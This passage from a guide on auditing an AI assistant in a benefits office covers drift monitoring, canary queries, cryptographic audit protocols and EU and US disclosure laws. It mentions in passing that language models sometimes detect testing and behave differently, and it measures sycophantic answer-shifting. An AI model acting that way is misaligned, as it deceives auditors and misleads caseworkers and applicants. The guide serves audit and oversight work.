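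When benefits office staff add new guidance on proof of income to the assistant's document collection, the assistant may treat the same file differently even though its code hasn't changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes to such collections, along with new models and prompts, among the reasons a regulated product may need reassessment.

The auditor can also cause a mismatch by testing through the wrong route. Software usually reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), which bypasses the chat window that people use. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions by both routes, within seconds of each other, to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The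 difference was much larger on one sycophancy test, which gave a model someone's account of a conflict, then a version with right and wrong reversed, and counted how often the model sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 percentage points more often in the chat window.

The researchers tried to copy the chat window's settings by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to their API requests, but the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They couldn't confirm that the chat window and the API used the same version of each model, so different model versions may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the auditor of the benefits office should run her tests through the screen that caseworkers use, or at least repeat a sample of them there.

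### Records that reveal a change

The log should store each output with the date, the exact model identifier, the versions of the system prompt and document collection, the user memory setting and the threshold in force. The supplier can log a fingerprint (a hash) of the system prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character changes. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the prompt she has read and checks that the same code appears beside last month's decisions.

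These entries come from the supplier's software, and an unannounced update by the model company may never show up in them. The auditor therefore also needs a fixed set of test files that she submits again at intervals. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change between two versions:

D = number of files whose outcome changed ÷ number of files in the set

Suppose the set has 500 files. The auditor runs it twice on the same version, and 15 outcomes differ, so D is 3 per cent from chance alone. This figure is realistic, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which repeat runs of the same model version differed 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. After an update, 40 outcomes differ from the earlier run, or 8 per cent. Chance would almost never produce such an increase (z = 3.5), so the system has probably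 changed.

The change may be an improvement, so the auditor has to look at the 40 files. If 30 of them are no longer recommended for fast approval and 24 of those 30 belong to group B, she should repeat the full bias test. She also has to compare the summaries, because D stays at zero if the assistant drops a landlord's letter from a summary but makes the same recommendation.

A fixed test set becomes less useful once the supplier has seen it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate earned on a known test set may not hold for new cases, so an auditor needs fresh test data that is independent of the model. The auditor can keep the 500 files for detecting change and use new ones to measure bias and accuracy.

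An automatic check can cover the time between these tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reported that model updates went largely unmonitored because existing methods cost too much to run regularly. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a newer method that uses very short prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, so even a slight change in the model shifts how often it produces each word. They monitored 53 low-cost commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public change log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

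Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service. They require direct access to the base model, so the supplier would have to give the office that access or run the checks for it. The checks can't show whether a change matters to applicants, and they wouldn't detect a new threshold in the output rule.

### When the auditor gets different answers

Auditors often have to announce an audit in advance. A supplier that recognised the audit queries could answer them differently from caseworkers' queries. Even if the supplier is honest, language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

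*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report on Meta's public advertisement library, which regulators can search for fraud. According to the report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators made, ran the same searches itself and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer fraudulent advertisements, while Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

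Very few altered answers can change the result of a small audit. Suppose the auditor submits 400 files, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. If the gap is one point wider than the audit permits, two changed answers bring it within the limit. Godinot and colleagues give the general minimum, rounded up to a whole number:

m = (true gap − permitted gap) × number of files from the smaller group

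With only 40 files from group B, a single changed answer would hide the same excess of 0.01.

Even an honest audit of 400 files couldn't measure a disparity of 0.01 reliably. At the office's approval rates of 40 and 30 per cent, the standard error of the gap is nearly five percentage points. The two altered answers therefore matter mainly when an audit ends in a pass or a fail and the system is just over the limit. But hiding a more serious excess of five points would take only 10 altered answers, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

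### Canary queries

To create a canary query, whose true output she has to know in advance, the auditor could submit a file through an ordinary caseworker account, note the recommendation, and include the same file in the official audit a few days later. If the official answer is different, she has to find out why. Godinot and colleagues calculate the probability that at least one canary exposes the manipulation:

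P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of queries in the audit, m is the number of answers the supplier alters, k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that the supplier can't tell a canary from any other query. The expression in brackets is the probability that one canary reveals nothing, and raising it to the power k gives the probability that all k canaries reveal nothing.

With 400 queries and 20 canaries, the auditor's chances are:

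| Altered answers | Caught if no canary is recognisable (q = 1) | Caught if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | 64% | 56% |
| 40 | 88% | 81% |

Canaries are good at exposing widespread alteration and poor at exposing a few well-chosen changes. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching two altered answers, the auditor would need canaries for more than two-thirds of her 400 queries. (This comes from an exact count, since the formula is accurate only when canaries are a small share of the audit.)

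Chance variation can also cause a false alarm. If resubmitting a file changes the assistant's outcome 3 per cent of the time, the probability that at least one of 20 canaries differs is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46 per cent, even if the supplier is honest. The auditor should therefore choose files that gave the same outcome every time in several earlier runs, and confirm any mismatch before accusing anyone. She also has to run the canaries shortly before the audit, so that an ordinary update doesn't look like deception.

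### Hiding the sample from the supplier

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that hides from the supplier which answers the auditor will use. In the benefits office, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the supplier agree on a large set of candidate files, say 2,000, that resembles the office's real applications.
2. The supplier runs all 2,000 files and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to the table without revealing the contents.
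3. The auditor picks 400 of the files at random and adds a few canaries from the same set.
4. She retrieves those answers by private information retrieval. She encrypts each request, and the supplier's server computes an encrypted reply without learning which entry she asked for.
5. She decrypts the replies and checks that they come from the table the supplier committed to. She then compares the canaries with their known outputs and calculates the gap between groups.

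The auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the supplier reveals little extra about its product.

Because the supplier doesn't know which answers count, it has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. Hiding one percentage point of the gap takes 10 changes in 2,000 balanced files, instead of two in 400. The share is the same, and the canary formula depends on the share, so the extra changes alone don't make detection likelier. Detection becomes likelier because the sampling is random. The auditor's 400 files may happen to show a wider gap than the full set, so a supplier that wants to be confident of passing has to push the gap well below the limit, which means changing a larger share of the answers.

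The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes that lets the supplier pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

m = (true gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ n_min)) × N_min

In this formula, n_min is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's sample and N_min is that group's size in the candidate set. For 200 files per group and a 95 per cent chance of passing, the square root adds a safety margin of 21 percentage points. If the permitted gap is smaller than this margin, the theorem can't guarantee the supplier that chance of passing, and the paper's calculations assume that the supplier removes the gap entirely.

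Godinot and colleagues treat this number of changes as the minimum a cheating supplier needs. Their theorem proves only that that many are enough, so a supplier might succeed with fewer.

They applied the formulas to simple classifiers trained on public data about credit defaults, reoffending (the COMPAS data) and hateful posts, and assumed that the supplier wanted to hide half of its gap. These are some of the calculated detection rates:

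| Data and groups compared | Canaries | Ordinary audit | Hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 20 | 37% | 60% |
| COMPAS, race | 50 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit defaults, gender | 50 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, language | 50 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The last row is so low because the original gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the files.

Detection often roughly doubled, but largely because of the assumptions. In all seven comparisons in the paper, the safety margin was wider than the permitted gap, so the calculation was based on the supplier erasing its whole gap instead of half, which requires altering twice the share of answers. If a supplier hid only half, canaries would catch it no more often than in an ordinary audit. But it would fail the fairness test about half the time, which is still a useful deterrent.

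The cryptography adds little computing time. Excluding the initial setup, a retrieval took about a thousandth of a second from the smallest table tested, which could hold far more than 2,000 yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from a table of 8 gibibytes. For a language model, running 2,000 files instead of 400 would probably add more computing time than the cryptography.

The protocol works only if the supplier takes part, willingly or because a regulator can compel it. The candidate files must also resemble the real caseload and include enough people from each group. The supplier sees all 2,000 files and could run them on a better version than the one caseworkers use. The digest fixes the answers but doesn't show which system produced them. The audit's only link to daily use is the canaries that the auditor has already run through ordinary accounts.

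### Proofs, secure hardware and independent answers

Other methods try to establish which system produced an answer, or whether the answer is plausible. They make very different demands on the supplier:

| Method | What the supplier must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sample | Answer the whole candidate set, commit to the answers and run the retrieval software | Whether caseworkers get the same answers |
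| Zero-knowledge proof | Commit to a model and compute proofs about its answers | Whether the test files resemble the caseload |
| Secure hardware | Run the model on special processors that sign a record of each calculation | Whether the outputs are fair, and whether the hardware is sound |
| Independent knowledge of the right answers | Answer the auditor's queries | Whether a wrong answer is a deception or an honest mistake |

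A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a method in which the supplier publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and weights, then proves that an audit result comes from that same data and those same weights. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) extends the idea to daily use. Clients' queries leave a record that the supplier can't alter, and the auditor later demands proofs for a sample of the answers. This closes the loophole in the hidden-sample protocol, because it tests the answers that real people received.

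Proofs are practical for small models. *FairZK* (2025) reports a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Language models are far larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for the zkLLM system to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, 400 answers would take 43 hours. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights, which a supplier may not want to reveal.

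The technology is improving quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware, although its proofs don't yet keep the weights secret. It cites another system, FlashProve, that keeps them secret at a similar speed, but with texts of 1,024 tokens, which is much shorter than many case files.

Secure hardware can already run tests on language models. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter, and it can sign a statement of which program it ran and on what data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a compressed 8-billion-parameter model this way. Their design also gives later users a signed record that the audited model produced the answers they received. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared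 with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and was about 100 times slower. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support secure processing. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar design for a public agency that scores grant applications. For each application, the hardware would sign a record that links the original document, the text the model received, the model and scoring rules, and the output. If the benefits office kept such records, an applicant who appealed could have an independent body confirm that the approved version had processed her unaltered file. Bicakci stresses that the record wouldn't prove that the evaluation was fair or correct.

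The auditor can do without special technology if she has her own source of correct answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) analyse an auditor who has a private set of correctly labelled cases and becomes suspicious when the system's answers differ too much from the labels. They prove that a supplier who knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor has to keep the labels secret.

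Unlike canaries, these cases show the correct answer, which may differ from the system's usual answer. The method therefore works only if an honest system is fairly accurate. If the benefits office's assistant normally gets 20 per cent of files wrong, the auditor can't treat a 20 per cent error rate in the audit as evidence of deception.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that all these defences assume an honest auditor. A practical start for the benefits office is to use queries from ordinary caseworker accounts, canaries, and a private set of files that experienced staff have re-examined. Access to the model's hidden layers improved detection in the experiment with small classifiers, so it is worth requesting if the auditor still has doubts. The office can ask for signed records from secure hardware when it renews the contract.

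### When to test again

The benefits office needs a routine that catches unannounced changes without repeating the whole audit every month:

- **Every day**, software compares the identifiers and fingerprints in the log with those of the audited version and reports any difference.
- **Every month**, the auditor or a trained member of staff resubmits the 500 fixed files. If chance variation is 3 per cent, more than 25 changed outcomes would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests, so that number should prompt an investigation.
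- **Every three months**, the auditor runs about 700 fresh files as name pairs and 200 files with different caseworker leanings.
- **Every year**, she repeats the full audit, including canaries, planted errors and a check of real decisions.

The daily check is needed because a developer can release and withdraw a harmful version between monthly tests, as OpenAI did within days with the GPT-4o update. An office with 20,000 files a year handles about 1,670 in a month, and the dated log lets it identify which decisions an untested version influenced.

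Some events should trigger a test immediately:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model, or an unexplained result in the monthly test | Bias, sycophancy and accuracy tests, then planted errors if the outputs have changed |
| New system prompt, or user memory switched on or off | Sycophancy tests with realistic histories, and name pairs |
| New threshold | Approval rates by group, recalculated from stored probabilities |
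| New guidance in the document collection, or a change in the law | Accuracy on files that the new rule affects, and name pairs |
| New screen layout or order of information | Planted errors, because staff may check less or more than before |
| A new type of applicant or benefit | Bias and accuracy tests on files from that group |
| A cluster of complaints or successful appeals | Re-examination of similar files by experienced staff |

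A new threshold is the easiest change to check, because the auditor can apply it to past files in a spreadsheet before the office adopts it.

Where possible, these tests should take place before caseworkers get the new version. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic checks that block an update until it meets set standards. The benefits office can use its contract to require notice of changes and a period in which the old and new versions run side by side. If the supplier has to fix a security fault overnight, the office can accept the update before testing it and mark every file the new version handles. If the tests then find a problem, the office can reopen the affected decisions.

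## Using the laws that require disclosure or audits

Most of the tests described so far require the benefits office and its supplier to cooperate. If either refuses, the auditor needs a legal right to information. Depending on the law, the person affected may have a right to an explanation, the institution to documents, the public to published results, or a regulator to carry out an inspection. An outside auditor can read whatever is published, but for the rest she usually has to work with whoever holds the right.

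The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include tools that help decide who gets public benefits, jobs or loans. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion, but it has applied since July 2023, so there is far more evidence of how it works.

### When the EU rules take effect

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as some medical devices. A hospital could therefore have to comply in 2027 for software that ranks job applicants and in 2028 for a diagnostic tool.

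If a supplier sells the first copy of a product before the deadline, the high-risk rules don't apply to that product until its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, later copies of the same type and model have the same exemption, so a supplier that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems that only banks or private employers use have no final deadline.

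The benefits office bought its assistant before the deadline, so it may not have to comply until 2030, depending on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the base model seems likely to count and correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt does not, but many other changes are harder to classify. If there is a dispute, the dated log of model versions and prompt fingerprints could become legal evidence. Until the duties apply, the office's contract is a more dependable source of information than the Act.

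### Explanations for the person affected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people in the EU to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

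This is the same comparison as in a paired test. An applicant who learns that one more payslip would have lowered her probability of ineligibility from 0.60 to 0.20 can send the payslip. Her explanation covers only her own case, so it can't reveal bias. An advice centre could collect explanations from many applicants and look for a pattern, but people who ask for explanations may differ from those who don't.

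The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, but a caseworker's signature does not necessarily rule it out. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Measurements of how much caseworkers rely on the assistant could therefore affect the office's legal duties. If caseworkers almost never depart from its recommendations, an applicant has a better argument that the signature is a formality.

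The AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. Under *Article 86* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a person can ask the institution what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, notes that the right applies only where other EU law, probably the GDPR, doesn't already provide one. It should therefore matter most where a caseworker actually makes the decision, with the system's help.

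It isn't clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it still applies from the original date of 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. An applicant who asks for an explanation before then would be safer relying on the GDPR as well.

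### Documents for the institution

Article 13 of the Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to provide instructions for use. These must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The auditor should ask for the instructions early because they contain claims she can check. If the stated accuracy is 92 per cent, for example, she can compare that with the system's accuracy on files that experienced staff have re-examined.

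The institution has duties of its own. According to *Article 26* in the European Commission's edition, it must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the supplier and the regulator if there is reason to think it poses a risk
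- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

The rule on logs does not guarantee that an annual audit will have a full year's records. An office that keeps logs for only six months will have lost half the year's records by the time of its annual audit. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the office may not control them. The contract should therefore require the supplier to hand over the logs, and the office should keep them until the next audit is complete, as far as data protection law allows.

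The oversight duty is hard to check from documents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. An office might show an auditor its training slides on the subject while its caseworkers miss 70 per cent of the assistant's errors. Planting errors and counting how many the caseworkers catch gives better evidence than a training record, though the Act sets no minimum catch rate.

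Some institutions must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. *Article 27*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of AI in credit and insurance. A private employer that ranks job applicants is generally exempt. The assessment must describe who will be affected, the likely harms, how the system will be overseen, and what the institution will do if something goes wrong. Because the assessment is a forecast, the auditor should compare it with her results. If the institution named women as the group most at risk and the tests show a gap by nationality, the assessment needs revising.

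None of this is an independent audit. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently cover only biometric systems, as a recital of the Omnibus confirms. The supplier of a benefits assistant assesses its own product, so its declaration of compliance with the Act doesn't show that an outsider has tested the product.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To compare outcomes by ethnicity or disability in an audit, an institution has to process data that the GDPR protects especially strictly. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which gives institutions a legal basis for processing this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article is in a chapter that already applies, and it covers other AI systems as well as high-risk ones.

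The institution must first establish that it can't check for bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. If the auditor wants to know only whether the assistant reacts to a foreign-sounding name, she can use invented applications and doesn't need applicants' real ethnicity. She has a stronger case for using real ethnicity data if she suspects that postcodes or document types disadvantage an ethnic group, because a name test would miss that.

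Another condition bars the institution from sending the sensitive data to other parties or giving them access to it, which may cause trouble for outside auditors. The safest arrangement is for the institution's own staff to run the auditor's calculations and give her the totals for each group. She then has to trust that they used the right files, though she can check the method on invented data. The article also doesn't require institutions to look for bias, so one that would rather not know can choose not to use the power.

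### Access for regulators and through the courts

Regulators can obtain much more than a private auditor can, and institutions must cooperate with them. The amended Article 77 also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents that suppliers and institutions keep under the Act. These bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act), which must obtain the documents from the supplier or institution if necessary. An auditor who suspects discrimination but can't get the supplier's test results could take her evidence to an equality body.

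She also needs to know which regulator is responsible. The EU's AI Office generally supervises a system if its supplier, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines. The benefits office's supplier built the assistant on another company's model, so a national authority is responsible. If the benefits office bought an assistant directly from the model's developer, the AI Office would normally supervise the supplier, and the national authority would still supervise the benefits office.

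Courts can sometimes order disclosure where no regulator has acted. Spain's energy suppliers use government software called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The transparency group Civio asked for the source code, and the government refused. On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code, rejecting objections based on intellectual property and security.

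The ruling is most useful for programs like BOSCO that apply fixed rules, since an expert can read the code and find a rule that contradicts the law. It would help less with the benefits office's assistant, whose probabilities come from a language model.

### Rules in North America

The Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, is one of the most useful rules for auditors. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, and it requires departments to publish an impact assessment. When departments buy proprietary software, they must also retain the right to access and test it for an audit or investigation. They have this right from the day they sign the contract, so an auditor doesn't have to negotiate access with a supplier that already knows what she is looking for.

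The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules in 2025 that require businesses to give notice of automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and to explain them on request. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A lender whose staff properly review each recommendation is exempt, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they do or just approve it. Separate state rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, also cover tools that only assist a decision, and require employers to keep related records for four years.

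Colorado passed a broader AI act in 2024 but delayed its effective date in 2025. An auditor there should check which text is in force before citing it.

The White House budget office sets the rules for US federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum (M-25-21) requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its effects. A December 2025 memorandum (M-26-04) requires agencies to obtain basic documentation from suppliers when buying language models. A president can replace these memoranda without new legislation, so they give less lasting protection than a statute.

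The main rules differ in what they make available and to whom:

| Rule | Who is bound | What they disclose | To whom | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Organisations making solely automated decisions with significant effects | How they used the person's data to reach the result | The person affected | 2018; ruling in February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Institutions using most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |
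| AI Act, Article 13 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Instructions for use, including accuracy | The institution | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private ones | Results of the rights assessment | The market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 77 | Suppliers and institutions, through the regulator | Documents kept under the Act | Bodies that protect fundamental rights | August 2026, but many of the documents are due only from December 2027 |
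| Spanish BOSCO ruling | The Spanish government | Source code | Civio | September 2025 |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Impact assessment | The public | 2019 |
| California's privacy rules | Businesses whose technology replaces human decisions | Notice and an explanation | The person affected | 1 January 2027 |
| Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies in New York City | Summary of a bias audit, and notice of the tool | The public and job applicants | July 2023 |

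Of the rules in the table, only Local Law 144 makes an institution publish measured differences between groups.

### What New York City's bias audits measure

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and its regulations, employers may not use certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by age or disability.

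The auditor reports the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In both cases she also reports the impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply.

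An impact ratio based on the median score can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate, but the published audit would not show this disparity.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias. They criticised the choice of measure, missing demographic data, unclear pooling of data and some audits' use of test data instead of real applicants' records.

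Missing demographic data can greatly change an audit's result. In an invented example, a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. It also selects 80 of another 200 applicants who didn't state their sex. In the worst case for women, the 80 selected were all men and the 120 rejected were all women. The tool would then have selected 280 of 480 men and 180 of 520 women, for a ratio of 0.59. The true ratio is probably less extreme, but a reader who sees only the 0.90 can't tell how far off it might be. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80 once they allowed for missing data.

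Even if its calculations were perfect, the hiring audit would leave out much of what the benefits office's auditor has to test. It doesn't compare equally qualified candidates, check whether the tool identifies good employees, or measure how recruiters use its scores.

### Why silence doesn't show a breach

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to job applicants from 13 (3 per cent). Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Such software doesn't always score candidates, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

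Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if it "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgment. The city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that weighs a score and an interview equally is therefore exempt, but one that gives the score 51 per cent of the weight needs an audit. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties, and applicants can't see the weights.

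Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. The employer might not use the kind of tool the law covers, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have received a bad result and chosen not to publish it. It might have complied by emailing applicants a notice, or have posted the report where nobody can find it. Researchers can therefore count the employers that have demonstrably complied, but not those that have broken the law.

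The same uncertainty affects the results that employers do publish. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which 96 per cent were above 0.80. The tools may produce results this even across groups, or employers with worse results may not have published them. If 20 employers commission audits and the 10 with low ratios withhold their reports, the public sees only the 10 reassuring ones. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

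Employers have a financial reason not to publish. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Publishing a low ratio could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability based on what they publish. A safe harbour would probably lead to more reports, but if it were too broad it would also protect employers that keep using a tool they know to be discriminatory. It would be better to protect only employers that correct the problem by a fixed date.

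Lawmakers could also require every employer that uses a hiring tool to file a short statement, even if it considers itself exempt, so that a missing statement would be more informative. The EU has a similar rule for suppliers. One that claims its Annex III system poses no significant risk, and so isn't high-risk, must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus reduced the information required but kept the duty to register. Regulators can therefore question the exemption, whereas in New York City an employer can claim one without anyone else knowing.

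An auditor with access to an employer can directly test its claim that a candidate's score counts for no more than other factors. The employer would find it hard to defend that claim if moving the score above the cut-off raised the chance of an interview from 20 to 80 per cent, while a much better reference raised it by only 10 percentage points.

### What the State Comptroller found

The Comptroller's two reviews of New York City's AI governance dealt mainly with tools that city agencies use. In December 2025 he published a separate audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that it covered July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called the enforcement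 "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

The clearest evidence comes from the Comptroller's auditors, who rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors identified 17 potential violations. These remain potential because the auditors shared some of Wright and colleagues' uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases, and it suggests that the department's reviews missed problems that other officials could see.

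The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the two-year period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's website. The article also reports that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city about hiring tools reached the right place. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that applicants are often unaware that an AI tool has screened them. Few complaints would therefore be likely even if violations were common.

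The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. More inspections would help, but they wouldn't remove the employers' discretion, which comes from the law's definition. The city would have to change its rules or the law to do that.

The benefits office can avoid one of New York's problems by keeping its old audit reports. The city has no public archive of employers' audit reports, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy, so they had to leave it out. If the office overwrote its reports, nobody could tell whether a gap between groups had grown.

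### The missing rule on sycophancy

None of these laws explicitly requires an institution to test whether a decision-support system shifts its answers towards the views of staff. The most direct official demand concerns consumer chatbots. In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs, asking for independent audits whose findings the auditors could publish without the companies' approval. The letter is not legally binding, but attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws.

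The letter addressed harm to people who confide in a chatbot. An audit of such conversations would miss the harm to benefits applicants, whose cases the assistant discusses only with caseworkers.

General duties might fill part of the gap. A recital of the Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness or accuracy among the risks that the high-risk rules address. A sycophantic assistant is arguably not robust, so a regulator could ask for sycophancy tests, but a supplier could reply that no standard requires them. The US memorandum on buying language models calls for truthful answers to requests for facts, but it doesn't require agencies to submit the same case twice with the user leaning opposite ways.

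A Local Law 144 audit could detect sycophancy only indirectly, as a lower selection rate for a group that recruiters distrust. The auditor couldn't tell from the rates whether the tool or the recruiters had caused the gap. Until a regulator requires the test, the benefits office can include it in its contract, for example by requiring the supplier to report, before every major update, the average shift for 200 files under each leaning.

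### Objections to mandatory audits

The EU gave cost as a reason for postponing its high-risk duties. The Omnibus cites a heavier compliance burden than expected and a risk of significantly higher implementation costs, which it attributes largely to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. This is a fair argument for giving suppliers time, since they would waste work by building a compliance system and then rebuilding it when the standard arrives. But offices can test outputs without a standard, so it is a weaker argument against doing that.

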